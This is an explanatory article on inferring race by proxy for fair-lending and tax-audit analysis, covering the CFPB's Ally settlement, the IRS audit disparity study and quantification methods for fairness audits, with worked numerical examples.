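Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee accused the CFPB of dropping safeguards to reach a number it had already announced. In 2013 the bureau's director, Richard Cordray, had said that Ally's policy harmed more than 235,000 minority borrowers, and a much smaller number of payments would have cast doubt on that figure. Internal documents show that employees compared payment rules with the 235,000 estimate, but also that they worried about victims going unpaid, which is a legitimate reason to prefer opt-out.

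The final count of 235,319 loans depended heavily on the payment rule. It therefore doesn't show that the proxy was accurate, although a CFPB official, Rebecca Gelfond, told committee staff that it "validated the proxy methodology". The CFPB projected that an opt-in rule would have paid far fewer people, yet Ally would have had the same number of minority borrowers under either rule. A better test would have been to ask a random sample of borrowers their race and compare the answers with BISG's estimates.

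When asked why claimants did not have to confirm their race under penalty of perjury, Gelfond said the agencies had considered and rejected the idea, and that "we are not in a position to question self-identification of race". This is a reasonable defence of the opt-in forms, which asked people to sign a statement that they belonged to an eligible group. It does not apply to the opt-out letters, which told people they were eligible without requiring them to self-identify.

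Some recipients of those letters were probably white. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, BISG gave 20,108 people a probability of being white below 10%, but 2,114 of them, or about 10.5%, had reported being white. The error rate for Ally's borrowers may well have been lower, since the cut-off was stricter. A white recipient could also be eligible through a minority co-borrower. But the 0.46% opt-out rate is a poor estimate of the share of recipients who were ineligible, because opting out meant turning down money.

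Each payment to an ineligible person left less for other borrowers, because the settlement fixed the fund at $80 million regardless of how many people qualified. Baines and Courchane had recommended that anyone receiving money from such a settlement verify their group membership. They also wanted any unclaimed money to go back to the lender, which would have given lenders a reason to favour strict checks.

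The 50% cut-off also left eligible people out. In the mortgage sample, about 22% of minority applicants had an estimated probability of more than 50% of being white, so they would not have received a letter under a similar rule. Ally borrowers whom the cut-off missed had to hear about the settlement some other way and, judging by the 94 claims, few did.

Eligibility depended on both race and whether the borrower had been "overcharged", which the CFPB defined as paying a higher markup than the average for white borrowers. The Republican staff objected that some white borrowers also paid more than that average, so a markup above it did not show that a dealer had discriminated against a particular person. The objection is sound, because even if the agencies had known everyone's race, they could not have used a gap between group averages to identify which borrowers would have paid less without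 discrimination.

### Whether the payments were misuse

The agencies used BISG to help people, and a wrong guess usually meant that someone received a cheque they weren't owed or missed one they were. That use is very different from a broker selling a list of pregnant women. Courts and regulators often have to award damages on imperfect evidence, and paying nobody would have left every victim uncompensated.

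Still, the agencies applied cut-offs to the probabilities, a method the CFPB had advised against for measurement. In a 2014 white paper, published after its employees had proposed payment thresholds, the CFPB argued that cut-offs usually undercount minority groups and can hide differences between them, so it used the probabilities directly in its statistical analyses. The two positions are compatible because an analyst can count someone as 0.4 of a minority borrower, but a settlement administrator has to decide whether to send that person a letter.

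To move from measurement to payment, the agencies needed no new model or additional data about the borrowers. They only had to sort people by scores that BISG could already produce. The settlement administrator, a company paid by Ally, then had one mailing list of people the government considered almost certainly from a minority and another of people it considered probably from one. Someone who wanted to deny those borrowers credit or sell them worse loans could have used the same lists, though neither the CFPB nor its critics reported that anyone did.

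The settlement also required Ally itself to work out which customers belonged to a minority, though it generally could not ask them their race. According to the CFPB, Ally paid another $38.9 million to people who had taken out loans in 2014 and whom it had "determined were both eligible and overcharged".

Individual borrowers' race became an issue in the case because of the form of the remedy. Baines and Courchane examined an alternative, paying dealers a flat fee instead of a share of the markup. This would have changed future prices without anyone estimating a borrower's race. They warned that it could raise costs for many borrowers, including minority borrowers. It also would not have compensated anyone for past overcharges.

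### The 2026 change to US credit rules

The Ally case relied on disparate impact, the principle that a lender can be liable for a policy that appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Evidence for such a claim is mostly statistical, so when lenders do not record borrowers' race, it has to be estimated.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau's main argument is that the act's wording does not support disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never taken this position before. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

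Under the new rule, a statistical gap like the one alleged against Ally would no longer be enough for the CFPB to bring a case. Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race. Estimates could help show that a criterion tracks race, but someone would also have to prove intent.

Lenders still have some reason to estimate borrowers' race. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises them to keep doing disparate-impact analysis because the Fair Housing Act and many states still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, for which lenders generally record race anyway. For car loans and credit cards, where BISG matters most, the legal pressure to check for disparities now comes mainly from the states. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer advocacy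 group that opposes the rule, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

The rule also keeps the limits on asking borrowers about race, so a car lender that wants to check its prices must still infer race. Lenders now have less reason to check. If they run fewer checks, they will create fewer lists of customers sorted by probable race, but they will also be less likely to notice if minority customers pay more.

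The courts may still restore the old rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, DC, arguing that the change conflicts with the act and that the CFPB did not properly respond to comments. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

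## Racial disparity in US tax audits

The agencies had to identify which of Ally's borrowers to pay, but a study of US tax audits only had to compare groups, so the researchers never had to label anyone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. They concluded that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

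The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers used BISG, with first names added, to estimate the probability that each return's main filer was Black. These probabilities averaged 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the population. A check against North Carolina voter records showed that they were much less reliable for individuals. Labelling everyone with a probability of at least 50% as Black would have found 68% of Black taxpayers, but 35% of the people labelled Black would not have been Black. A 90% cut-off would have found only 29% of Black taxpayers, and 14% of its labels would still have been wrong.

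The wide range of 2.9 to 4.7 comes from using two different methods to turn the same probabilities into audit rates. Sampling error contributes little because there are so many returns.

### Three estimates from the same data

Suppose two areas have 100 taxpayers each. The first is 80% Black and has an audit rate of 8%, while the second is 20% Black and has an audit rate of 2%. If race can be inferred only from where people live, each taxpayer in the first area has an 80% probability of being Black, and each taxpayer in the second has a 20% probability.

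The simplest method assigns each person to their most likely group. Everyone in the first area then counts as Black and everyone in the second as non-Black, which gives audit rates of 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 percentage points.

Weighting instead splits each person between the two groups by probability. This assigns 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 of the 10 audits to Black taxpayers and 3.2 to others. Each group totals 100 people, so the audit rates are 6.8% and 3.2%, a gap of 3.6 points.

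Regression fits a straight line to the audit rate as a function of the probability of being Black. Here the audit rate rises by 6 percentage points as the probability rises by 60 points. Extending the line gives an audit rate of zero for people who are certainly not Black and 10% for people who certainly are, a gap of 10 points.

The right answer depends on whom the agency audits within each area. If it considers only the area, Black and non-Black neighbours face the same risk, and the true gap is 3.6 points. If it instead audits only Black taxpayers, at a rate of 10% everywhere, it audits 8 of the 80 Black taxpayers in the first area and 2 of the 20 in the second, and the true gap is 10 points. Both policies produce the same audit rates in both areas, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one the agency follows, even with thousands more areas that show the same pattern.

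### When the true gap lies between two estimates

Elzayn and colleagues worked out how far weighting and regression miss the true gap. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 if it does not, let *B* be 1 if the filer is Black and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the estimated probability that the filer is Black. If the probabilities are calibrated and the sample is very large:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

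regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The covariance in the first formula is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher probabilities more often. When both are positive, weighting underestimates the gap and regression overestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates. When both are negative, the errors are reversed, but the true gap still lies between the estimates. If the signs differ, the estimates are either both too low or both too high, so the true gap lies outside their range.

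The researchers had reasons to expect two positive signs. Black Americans are less likely to be married, a difference that names and addresses do not fully capture, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules on claiming children. Black people with more distinctively Black names also tend to be poorer, and over part of the income range poorer people face more audits.

To test this, Elzayn and colleagues used about 1.6 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race appeared in voter records. Both covariances were positive. After the researchers recalibrated the probabilities for the state, weighting gave a gap in audit rates of about 0.5 percentage points and regression gave about 1.1. The actual gap was 0.84 points, which lay between the two estimates. Nationally, weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, while regression gave 1.71% and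 0.36%. The national gap was therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns.

North Carolina voters may not be typical of American taxpayers. The researchers got similar results in six other states, but all seven are in the South. The bracket was also less certain for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, because the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero for them. Their actual gap in North Carolina was 0.20 points, slightly above the 0.18 that regression gave nationally, so 0.18 can't be relied on as an upper limit.

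A weaker proxy gives a wider range. When the researchers used only addresses, the estimates were 0.70 and 1.74 points. The weighted gap equals the regression gap multiplied by Var(*b*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the average probability. This factor is 0.36 in the two-area example and about 0.6 in the tax data. It reaches 1 only when the proxy gives every person a probability of 0% or 100%.

### What the data show without those conditions

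Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that proxy data generally give only a range for the gap unless one makes assumptions about how race relates to outcomes among people with the same proxy data. They also gave a method for calculating the range. In the two-area example, all 10 audits could have fallen on Black taxpayers or all 10 on non-Black taxpayers, so the gap could be anywhere from +10 to −10 points. Elzayn and colleagues report that, for the tax data, these bounds did not show which group the IRS audited more. Their conclusion therefore depends on the voter records as well as the race probabilities.

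In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues use a small sample of people whose race is known to check the signs of the covariances. They also extend the method to other measures of fairness, such as the difference between groups in false positive rates. In their tests on voting and criminal justice data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

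McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, get a single estimate rather than a range by assuming instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. If people in the first area with surnames more common among Black Americans were audited more than their neighbours, this would suggest that race mattered within the area. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It could still mislead if surname is related to income among people of the same race in the same place.

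### How racial labels distort a gap

Chen and colleagues explained why assigning people to groups by a probability threshold tends to exaggerate gaps. The people labelled Black mostly live in heavily Black areas, and those labelled white mostly live in heavily white ones. If the heavily Black areas are also poorer, the labelled groups differ more than the real ones do. In the two-area example, when audits depend only on the area, this labelling gives a gap of 6 points instead of 3.6.

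Racial differences in audit rates within an area can push the error the other way. If the agency audits only Black taxpayers, labelling still gives a gap of 6 points, but the true gap is 10. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates can change a lot with the choice of threshold, which is largely arbitrary. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), neither thresholding nor weighting converges to the true gap under realistic assumptions, however large the sample.

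Fairness auditors often put inferred race into a regression that also controls for other factors, such as a driver's accident record. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines the effect of entering race as a label instead of a probability. Regulators in Colorado and New York have considered inferring race to test insurers for discrimination, so this choice may soon affect insurance prices.

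Each labelled group contains some people from other groups, so the effect estimated for it mixes the effects on different groups. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 a year for insurance on average and white drivers pay $1,000. If 30% of the drivers labelled Black are white and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the labelled groups pay averages of $1,140 and $1,010. The real gap of $200 then appears to be $130. This assumes that mislabelled drivers pay the same on average as others of their race.

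That assumption failed when Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, whose race they knew, to car insurance premiums. Errors in inferred race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of each postal area, and they remained correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. As a result, using inferred race could make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it was. However, the premiums were averages for postal areas, so the data cannot show whether insurers charge neighbours of different races different prices.

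### What a wrong estimate costs

A wrong group estimate can harm people even if nobody is labelled. In the two-area example, suppose the agency audits only Black taxpayers but an auditor reports the weighted gap of 3.6 points. The report would understate the disparity by almost two-thirds. It would also make deliberate discrimination look like a side effect of where people live, so the agency might change how it chooses areas and leave the discrimination in place.

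If audits depend only on the area, reporting the regression gap of 10 points would wrongly imply that the agency never audits anyone who isn't Black. There would still be a real disparity of 3.6 points to investigate. A company falsely accused in this way might pay damages for something it had not done, or abandon a policy that treated neighbours alike.

False accusations are probably easier to discover than false reassurances, because the accused organisation has a reason to challenge them and often the money to do so. Lenders, for example, paid for a study of BISG's errors. A false reassurance tends to end the investigation, and the people harmed may never learn they had anything to challenge.

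An auditor can reduce both risks by reporting the whole range and the conditions it depends on. In the tax study, both ends of the range indicated a large disparity in the same direction, so the IRS could act without knowing the exact figure.

### Why the IRS audited more Black taxpayers

The IRS audited Black taxpayers who claimed the EITC at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, which accounted for 70% to 73% of the total gap. Another 20% or so arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and claimants of every race faced more audits than other taxpayers. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits.

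The IRS could not look up filers' race when it chose these returns, and a largely automated system made most of the selections. To find the cause of the disparity, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. The IRS had checked these returns almost line by line, so the researchers could see the mistakes in each one. They then simulated different rules for choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. The table gives their weighted estimates.

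| Selection rule | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the gap depended on what the rule targeted. The IRS's main selection programme targeted people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which can produce a payment even when no tax is due. These mistakes often concerned children. An estimated 27% of Black claimants had listed a child or other dependent they were not entitled to claim, compared with 16% of others. One likely reason is that unmarried people generally cannot claim a live-in partner's child, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates.

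The largest sums of unpaid tax, by contrast, came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black, so selecting audits by total unpaid tax would have reversed the gap.

Real differences in overclaimed credits explain only part of the disparity. A rule that identified the largest overclaims perfectly would have produced a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with the actual 2.0. Missing data may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The researchers could not publish the details of the IRS's confidential selection methods, so their simulations only approximate the actual system.

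Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would also have raised the annual cost of audits from $13 million to $134 million. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The change would have increased the amount of underreported tax found from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion.

### What the IRS did about it

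In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers "may be audited at higher rates". By September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had validated the study's general findings. It promised to substantially reduce audits focused on refundable credits. It had also changed how its scoring system used information about where children live and was piloting two new ways to select returns.

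Werfel also said that the probabilities of race "have not been and will not be used" to choose individual taxpayers for audit. For the Stanford-led study, Treasury economists handled the names and gave the outside researchers anonymised results. But the IRS's research division can still calculate race probabilities for every taxpayer, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The agency's policy, rather than any technical limit, keeps these estimates out of enforcement.

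In September 2024 a subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity said it did not have enough data to judge whether the changes were working. Its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) recommended that the IRS collect data on race. Collecting it would remove much of the uncertainty about the gap, but would also give the agency a more accurate record of individuals' race than any proxy could.

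The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that by May 2025 the IRS had significantly reduced audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims and largely replaced its old scoring model, but had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS considered it too early to report results while most audits were still open. It agreed to set measurable goals and said it planned to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

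Conducting fewer audits does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved EITC audits for every group, the gap in percentage points would also halve, but Black claimants would still be audited at about three times the rate of other claimants. To reduce that ratio, the IRS would have to change which returns it selects.

Pressure to audit EITC claimants may also return. The advisory subcommittee had blamed part of the disparity on demands from Congress and government watchdogs to reduce improper payments. In August 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the improper payment rate for refundable credits had risen from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. A month later, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.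 These figures describe credits and incomes, so finding out whether the racial gap has narrowed would require estimating taxpayers' race again.

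## Estimating group shares by quantification

Auditors who only want to compare groups, as the tax researchers did, can also use quantification, the machine-learning approach that Fabris and colleagues proposed for fairness audits. The 2023 journal version of their paper is the main statement of the argument that an audit needs only group shares. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) traces the term "quantification" to a 2005 paper by Forman and lists uses in market research, ecology and epidemiology, where totals matter more than individual cases.

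### Why two shares are enough

Suppose a lender approves a share *a* of its *N* applicants. Let *p*₁ be the prevalence of a group among the approved and *p*₀ its prevalence among the rejected. The lender approved *aN* people, of whom *p*₁*aN* belong to the group, and rejected (1 − *a*)*N* people, of whom *p*₀(1 − *a*)*N* belong to it. Dividing the approved members by all the members gives the group's approval rate, and *N* cancels out:

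group's approval rate = *ap*₁ / (*ap*₁ + (1 − *a*)*p*₀)

Replacing *p*₁ with 1 − *p*₁ and *p*₀ with 1 − *p*₀ gives the rate for everyone else, and the difference between the two rates is the disparity. The lender already knows *a*, so the auditor only has to estimate *p*₁ and *p*₀.

Fabris and colleagues show that the same approach works for other common measures of fairness. For example, to compare how often a lender approves people from different groups who would repay, an auditor needs a group's share of all applicants who would repay and its share of the approved applicants who would repay. But the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the researchers tested only the gap in approval rates.

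Small groups are harder to audit this way. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants, and a group makes up 1% of the approved and 2% of the rejected. The group's approval rate is 25%. If the auditor estimates the group's share of the approved as 2% instead of 1%, the estimated approval rate rises to 40%, so a one-point error in the share causes a 15-point error in the approval rate.

### The procedure

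The method uses three sets of records. The lender trained its approval model on the first, which does not need to include the sensitive attribute. The second is a small auxiliary set in which the attribute is known, perhaps from a voluntary survey. The third contains the applicants to audit, whose attributes are unknown. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Run the approval model on the auxiliary set, and separate the people it approves from those it rejects.
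2. Train one quantifier on the approved people and another on the rejected.
3. Run the approval model on the applicants to audit, and separate them in the same way.
4. Use the first quantifier to estimate *p*₁ and the second to estimate *p*₀.
5. Put both estimates into the formula.

Before the last step, the researchers adjust each estimate very slightly, as if one more applicant with the average make-up of the auxiliary set had joined the group. This prevents a division by zero.

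The procedure still requires some people to disclose their sensitive attribute. All the quantifiers that Fabris and colleagues tested, except a simple baseline, also rely on a classifier that scores individuals.

It is designed for audits inside a company, where the auditor has every input that the approval model uses. This removes the bias that affected weighting in the tax study, because a lender's model gives two applicants with identical inputs the same result, whatever their group. If the auditor's probabilities use all of those inputs and are calibrated, adding them up gives the correct gap. The advantage disappears if loan officers can override the model for reasons not in the data.

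### Raw and corrected counts

The simplest quantifier, classify and count, runs a classifier on each person and reports the share flagged as group members. It is equivalent to the threshold method in the previous section.

Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 applicants. An auditor's classifier correctly flags 80% of group members and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It flags 32% of the approved applicants (128 people) and 50% of the rejected applicants (300 people). Counting every flagged applicant as a group member, and no one else, gives an approval rate of 128 out of 428, or 30%, for the group and 272 out of 572, or 48%, for everyone else.

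The auditor can do better by using the classifier's error rates. If *p* is the group's true prevalence, *s* the share of members caught and *f* the share of non-members wrongly flagged, the share of people flagged is *c* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the adjusted count:

*p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the approved applicants this is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20%. For the rejected applicants it is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 50%. So 80 approved and 300 rejected applicants belong to the group. Its approval rate is 80 out of 380, or 21%, compared with 320 out of 620, or 52%, for everyone else. The gap is 31 points, while raw counting gave 18.

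The adjustment corrects the total without identifying which people the classifier got wrong. Of the 128 approved applicants whom the classifier flagged, 64 are not members. Among the rejected applicants, the raw count was already right because the classifier wrongly flagged 60 people and missed 60 members.

Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies errors. In this example, a one-point error in the share flagged becomes a 1.7-point error in the prevalence. If the classifier caught only 55% of members and wrongly flagged 45% of others, it would become a 10-point error. The auditor must also estimate *s* and *f* from the auxiliary set, which may contain few members of the group.

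### Using probabilities

A probabilistic count adds up each person's probability of belonging to the group, as the tax study's weighting method did. Suppose half of the people in the auxiliary set are members. Then 80% of the people flagged there are members, as are 20% of those not flagged, so the classifier gives flagged people a probability of 80% and everyone else 20%. Among the approved applicants, the average probability is 0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 20%, or about 39%. This is much too high, because the probabilities reflect an auxiliary set in which members were more common than among the approved applicants.

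The adjusted probabilistic count corrects this with the same formula, replacing *s* and *f* with the average probabilities for members and non-members. In the example these are 68% and 32%, so the estimate is again (0.392 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 20%.

Fabris and colleagues recommend SLD, a method named after its inventors, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between updating individual probabilities and updating the estimated prevalence. The initial average of 39% suggests that members are rarer among the approved applicants than in the auxiliary set, where they were 50%. SLD therefore multiplies each person's odds of membership by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, (0.39/0.61) / (0.50/0.50). This lowers the probability for flagged people from 80% to 72% and for others from 20% to 14%. The average is now about 32%, so SLD lowers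 the probabilities again. The estimate falls to 28%, then 26%, and eventually settles at 20%.

| Method | Group's share of approved | Group's share of rejected | Group's approval rate | Others' approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 32% | 50% | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Probabilistic count | 39% | 50% | 34% | 45% | 10 points |
| Either adjusted count, or SLD | 20% | 50% | 21% | 52% | 31 points |

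The three corrected methods give the same result because the example uses only two scores and exact error rates. With real data, the auditor has to estimate the error rates, and the methods' results can differ widely.

Fabris and colleagues also tested HDy, which makes one histogram of scores for known members and another for known non-members. It then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the scores in the audited data. If a mixture of 20% members and 80% non-members fits best, the estimated prevalence is 20%.

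The example also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates among approved and rejected applicants. But the members a lender approves may look quite different from those it rejects. Suppose the classifier catches only 60% of the approved members. It would then flag 28% of the approved applicants, and an auditor who still assumed 80% would estimate a prevalence of 13% instead of 20%. The procedure therefore trains separate quantifiers for approved and rejected applicants. When the researchers used one quantifier for both, SLD and the adjusted probabilistic count became much less accurate, and the corrections could make the estimates worse than raw counting.

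### Accuracy on three datasets

The researchers tested the methods on three public datasets that record the sensitive attribute, so they could hide it and check the estimates.

- Adult contains 45,222 people from a 1994 US survey. The decision model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the hidden attribute is sex. The researchers removed a column with the values "husband" and "wife", which would nearly have given the answer away.
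- COMPAS contains 5,278 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts reoffending, and the hidden attribute is whether the defendant is Black or white.
- CreditCard contains 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank in 2005. The model predicts default, and the hidden attribute is sex.

The researchers divided each dataset into three equal parts and used every part in every role. They simulated five problems that an auditor might face. The first was a change in the group's prevalence in the audited data, as might happen when a lender's customers change. The second was a change in its prevalence in the auxiliary set, as might happen when some groups are less willing to answer a survey. The third was a smaller auxiliary set, with as few as 1,000 people. The last two were distortions of the data used to train the decision model, one from selecting a biased sample and the other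 from changing the recorded outcomes. In total, they made more than 700,000 estimates of the gap.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for two of these tests. In the first, prevalence shifts in the audited data. In the second, the size of the auxiliary set varies and prevalence does not shift.

| Method | Adult, shift | COMPAS, shift | CreditCard, shift | Adult, no shift | COMPAS, no shift | CreditCard, no shift |
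|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Probabilistic count | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted count | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| HDy | 11.0 | 26.7 | 25.1 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| Copying the auxiliary set's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

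SLD was the most accurate method on all three datasets when prevalence shifted in the audited data. It was also the most accurate when prevalence shifted in the auxiliary set, with average errors of 8.1 points on Adult, 16.0 on COMPAS and 17.1 on CreditCard. That test used auxiliary sets of 1,000 people, which were too small for the adjusted counts to work reliably. In the worst cases on Adult, the adjusted count estimated the gap at −100 points when it was about +30.

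Without a shift, the probabilistic count did about as well as any method, but so did copying the group's shares from the auxiliary set. An auditor who knew there was no shift could measure the gap in the auxiliary set and would not need a quantifier.

All the corrected methods did much worse on COMPAS and CreditCard than on Adult when prevalence shifted. Fabris and colleagues note that the sensitive attribute seems harder to infer in those two datasets. For COMPAS, the classifier predicted race from age, the current charge and counts of past offences. The accuracy of the group estimates therefore depended partly on how well the data could predict each person's sensitive attribute, even though the auditor did not want to infer it for anyone.

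SLD's performance also depended on the type of classifier. The results above use logistic regression, which produces probabilities directly. The researchers repeated the tests with support vector machines, whose scores need converting into probabilities. With a shift in the auxiliary set, SLD's average error on CreditCard rose from 17.1 points with logistic regression to 44.5 with support vector machines, more than twice the probabilistic count's 20.9.

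### Whether the errors are small enough

An average error of 5.5 points would be acceptable for a first check on the lender in the worked example, whose gap is 31 points, but far too large for the tax study, where the gap was about one point. The errors of 17 and 19 points on the other datasets could hide a serious disparity or make one appear where none exists. SLD came within 10 points of the true gap in 85% of the Adult estimates, but in only 39% of those on COMPAS and 33% on CreditCard.

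The researchers deliberately made these tests severe by varying the group's prevalence among approved or rejected people from 0% to 100%, which moved the gap on Adult from its usual value of about 30 points to values between −70 and +90. González and colleagues report that critics of this kind of test have called such shifts unrealistic. The errors of the raw and probabilistic counts grow with the size of the shift, so SLD's advantage would probably be smaller in an ordinary audit.

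Still, an auditor often won't know how large the shift is. On Adult, choosing SLD over the probabilistic count adds about 1 point of error when there is no shift but cuts 24 when the shift is severe. On COMPAS, it adds about 10 points when there is no shift and cuts 17 when the shift is severe. Fabris and colleagues recommend SLD when nobody has carefully studied how the data have changed, which is sensible given these figures.

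A good survey could be even better than quantification. If the lender in the worked example had a random sample of 1,000 applicants who all stated their group, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 points. Quantification is most useful when such a sample is unavailable because too few people answer or those who do are unrepresentative.

Fabris and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, so an auditor using their method could not tell a precise estimate from a poor one. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) partly fills this gap by testing 95% intervals on 42 datasets of text, images and tables. After tuning, the best methods' coverage of individual shares was about 3 percentage points away from 95% on average. It was about 13 points away when every group's share had to fall within its interval at once. Resampling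 the data around a raw count gave coverage of individual shares 39 points away from 95%, because it put narrow intervals around biased estimates.

In the same study, two versions of a newer method, KDEy, were more accurate on average than SLD. KDEy works like HDy but uses smooth curves instead of histograms and can handle more than two groups. The probabilistic count ranked last, below the raw count.

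Intervals also narrow when the classifier better separates members from non-members, according to *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025). A precise audit may therefore need a classifier that is good at identifying individuals.

Even then, a small gap may be hard to detect. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used probabilities to estimate income disparities across an unobserved attribute in 30,162 records from the Adult dataset. For the best-measured comparison, the estimate was 0.034, close to the benchmark of 0.028. But its standard error was 0.017, so a 95% interval would run from almost 0 to about 0.07.

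### When the corrections make things worse

The corrected methods assume that only the group's prevalence differs between the auxiliary set and the audited data. Members in one must resemble members in the other, as must non-members. This assumption might hold if members are less willing to answer a survey but those who answer are typical. Because the procedure uses separate quantifiers, it can also allow for rejected members being less willing to answer than approved ones. The assumption would fail if richer members were more likely to answer than poorer members with the same decision.

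In the worked example, the classifier flagged 32% of the approved applicants, which the adjustment converted into a prevalence of 20%. But suppose fewer applicants were flagged because the lender had started advertising in different areas, while 80% of flagged people and 20% of the others still belonged to the group. The probabilities would still be calibrated, and the correct prevalence would be 39%. If the rejected applicants' figures stayed the same, the approval gap would be 10 points instead of 31.

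The flags are identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot use them to determine which answer is right. The auditor needs other evidence about how the applicants changed, such as a new survey or records of where the lender advertised.

Researchers call the second kind of change covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that the probabilistic count handled it better than the adjusted probabilistic count, SLD or KDEy, the reverse of their ranking under prevalence shift. González and colleagues tested several kinds of change and found no method robust to all of them.

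An approval gap can also change after a lender passes an audit, even if the lender keeps the same model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when the share of people with a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, changes differently across groups. If people with the same group and outcome otherwise look as they did before, the model's error rates for each group stay the same, but the gap in approval rates can change substantially.

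### Search rankings

Recruiters on a job platform usually see a ranked list of candidates instead of approvals and rejections. People near the top get the most attention, so an auditor needs to know each group's share at different points in the list. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2026) extended quantification to rankings and to attributes with more than two categories.

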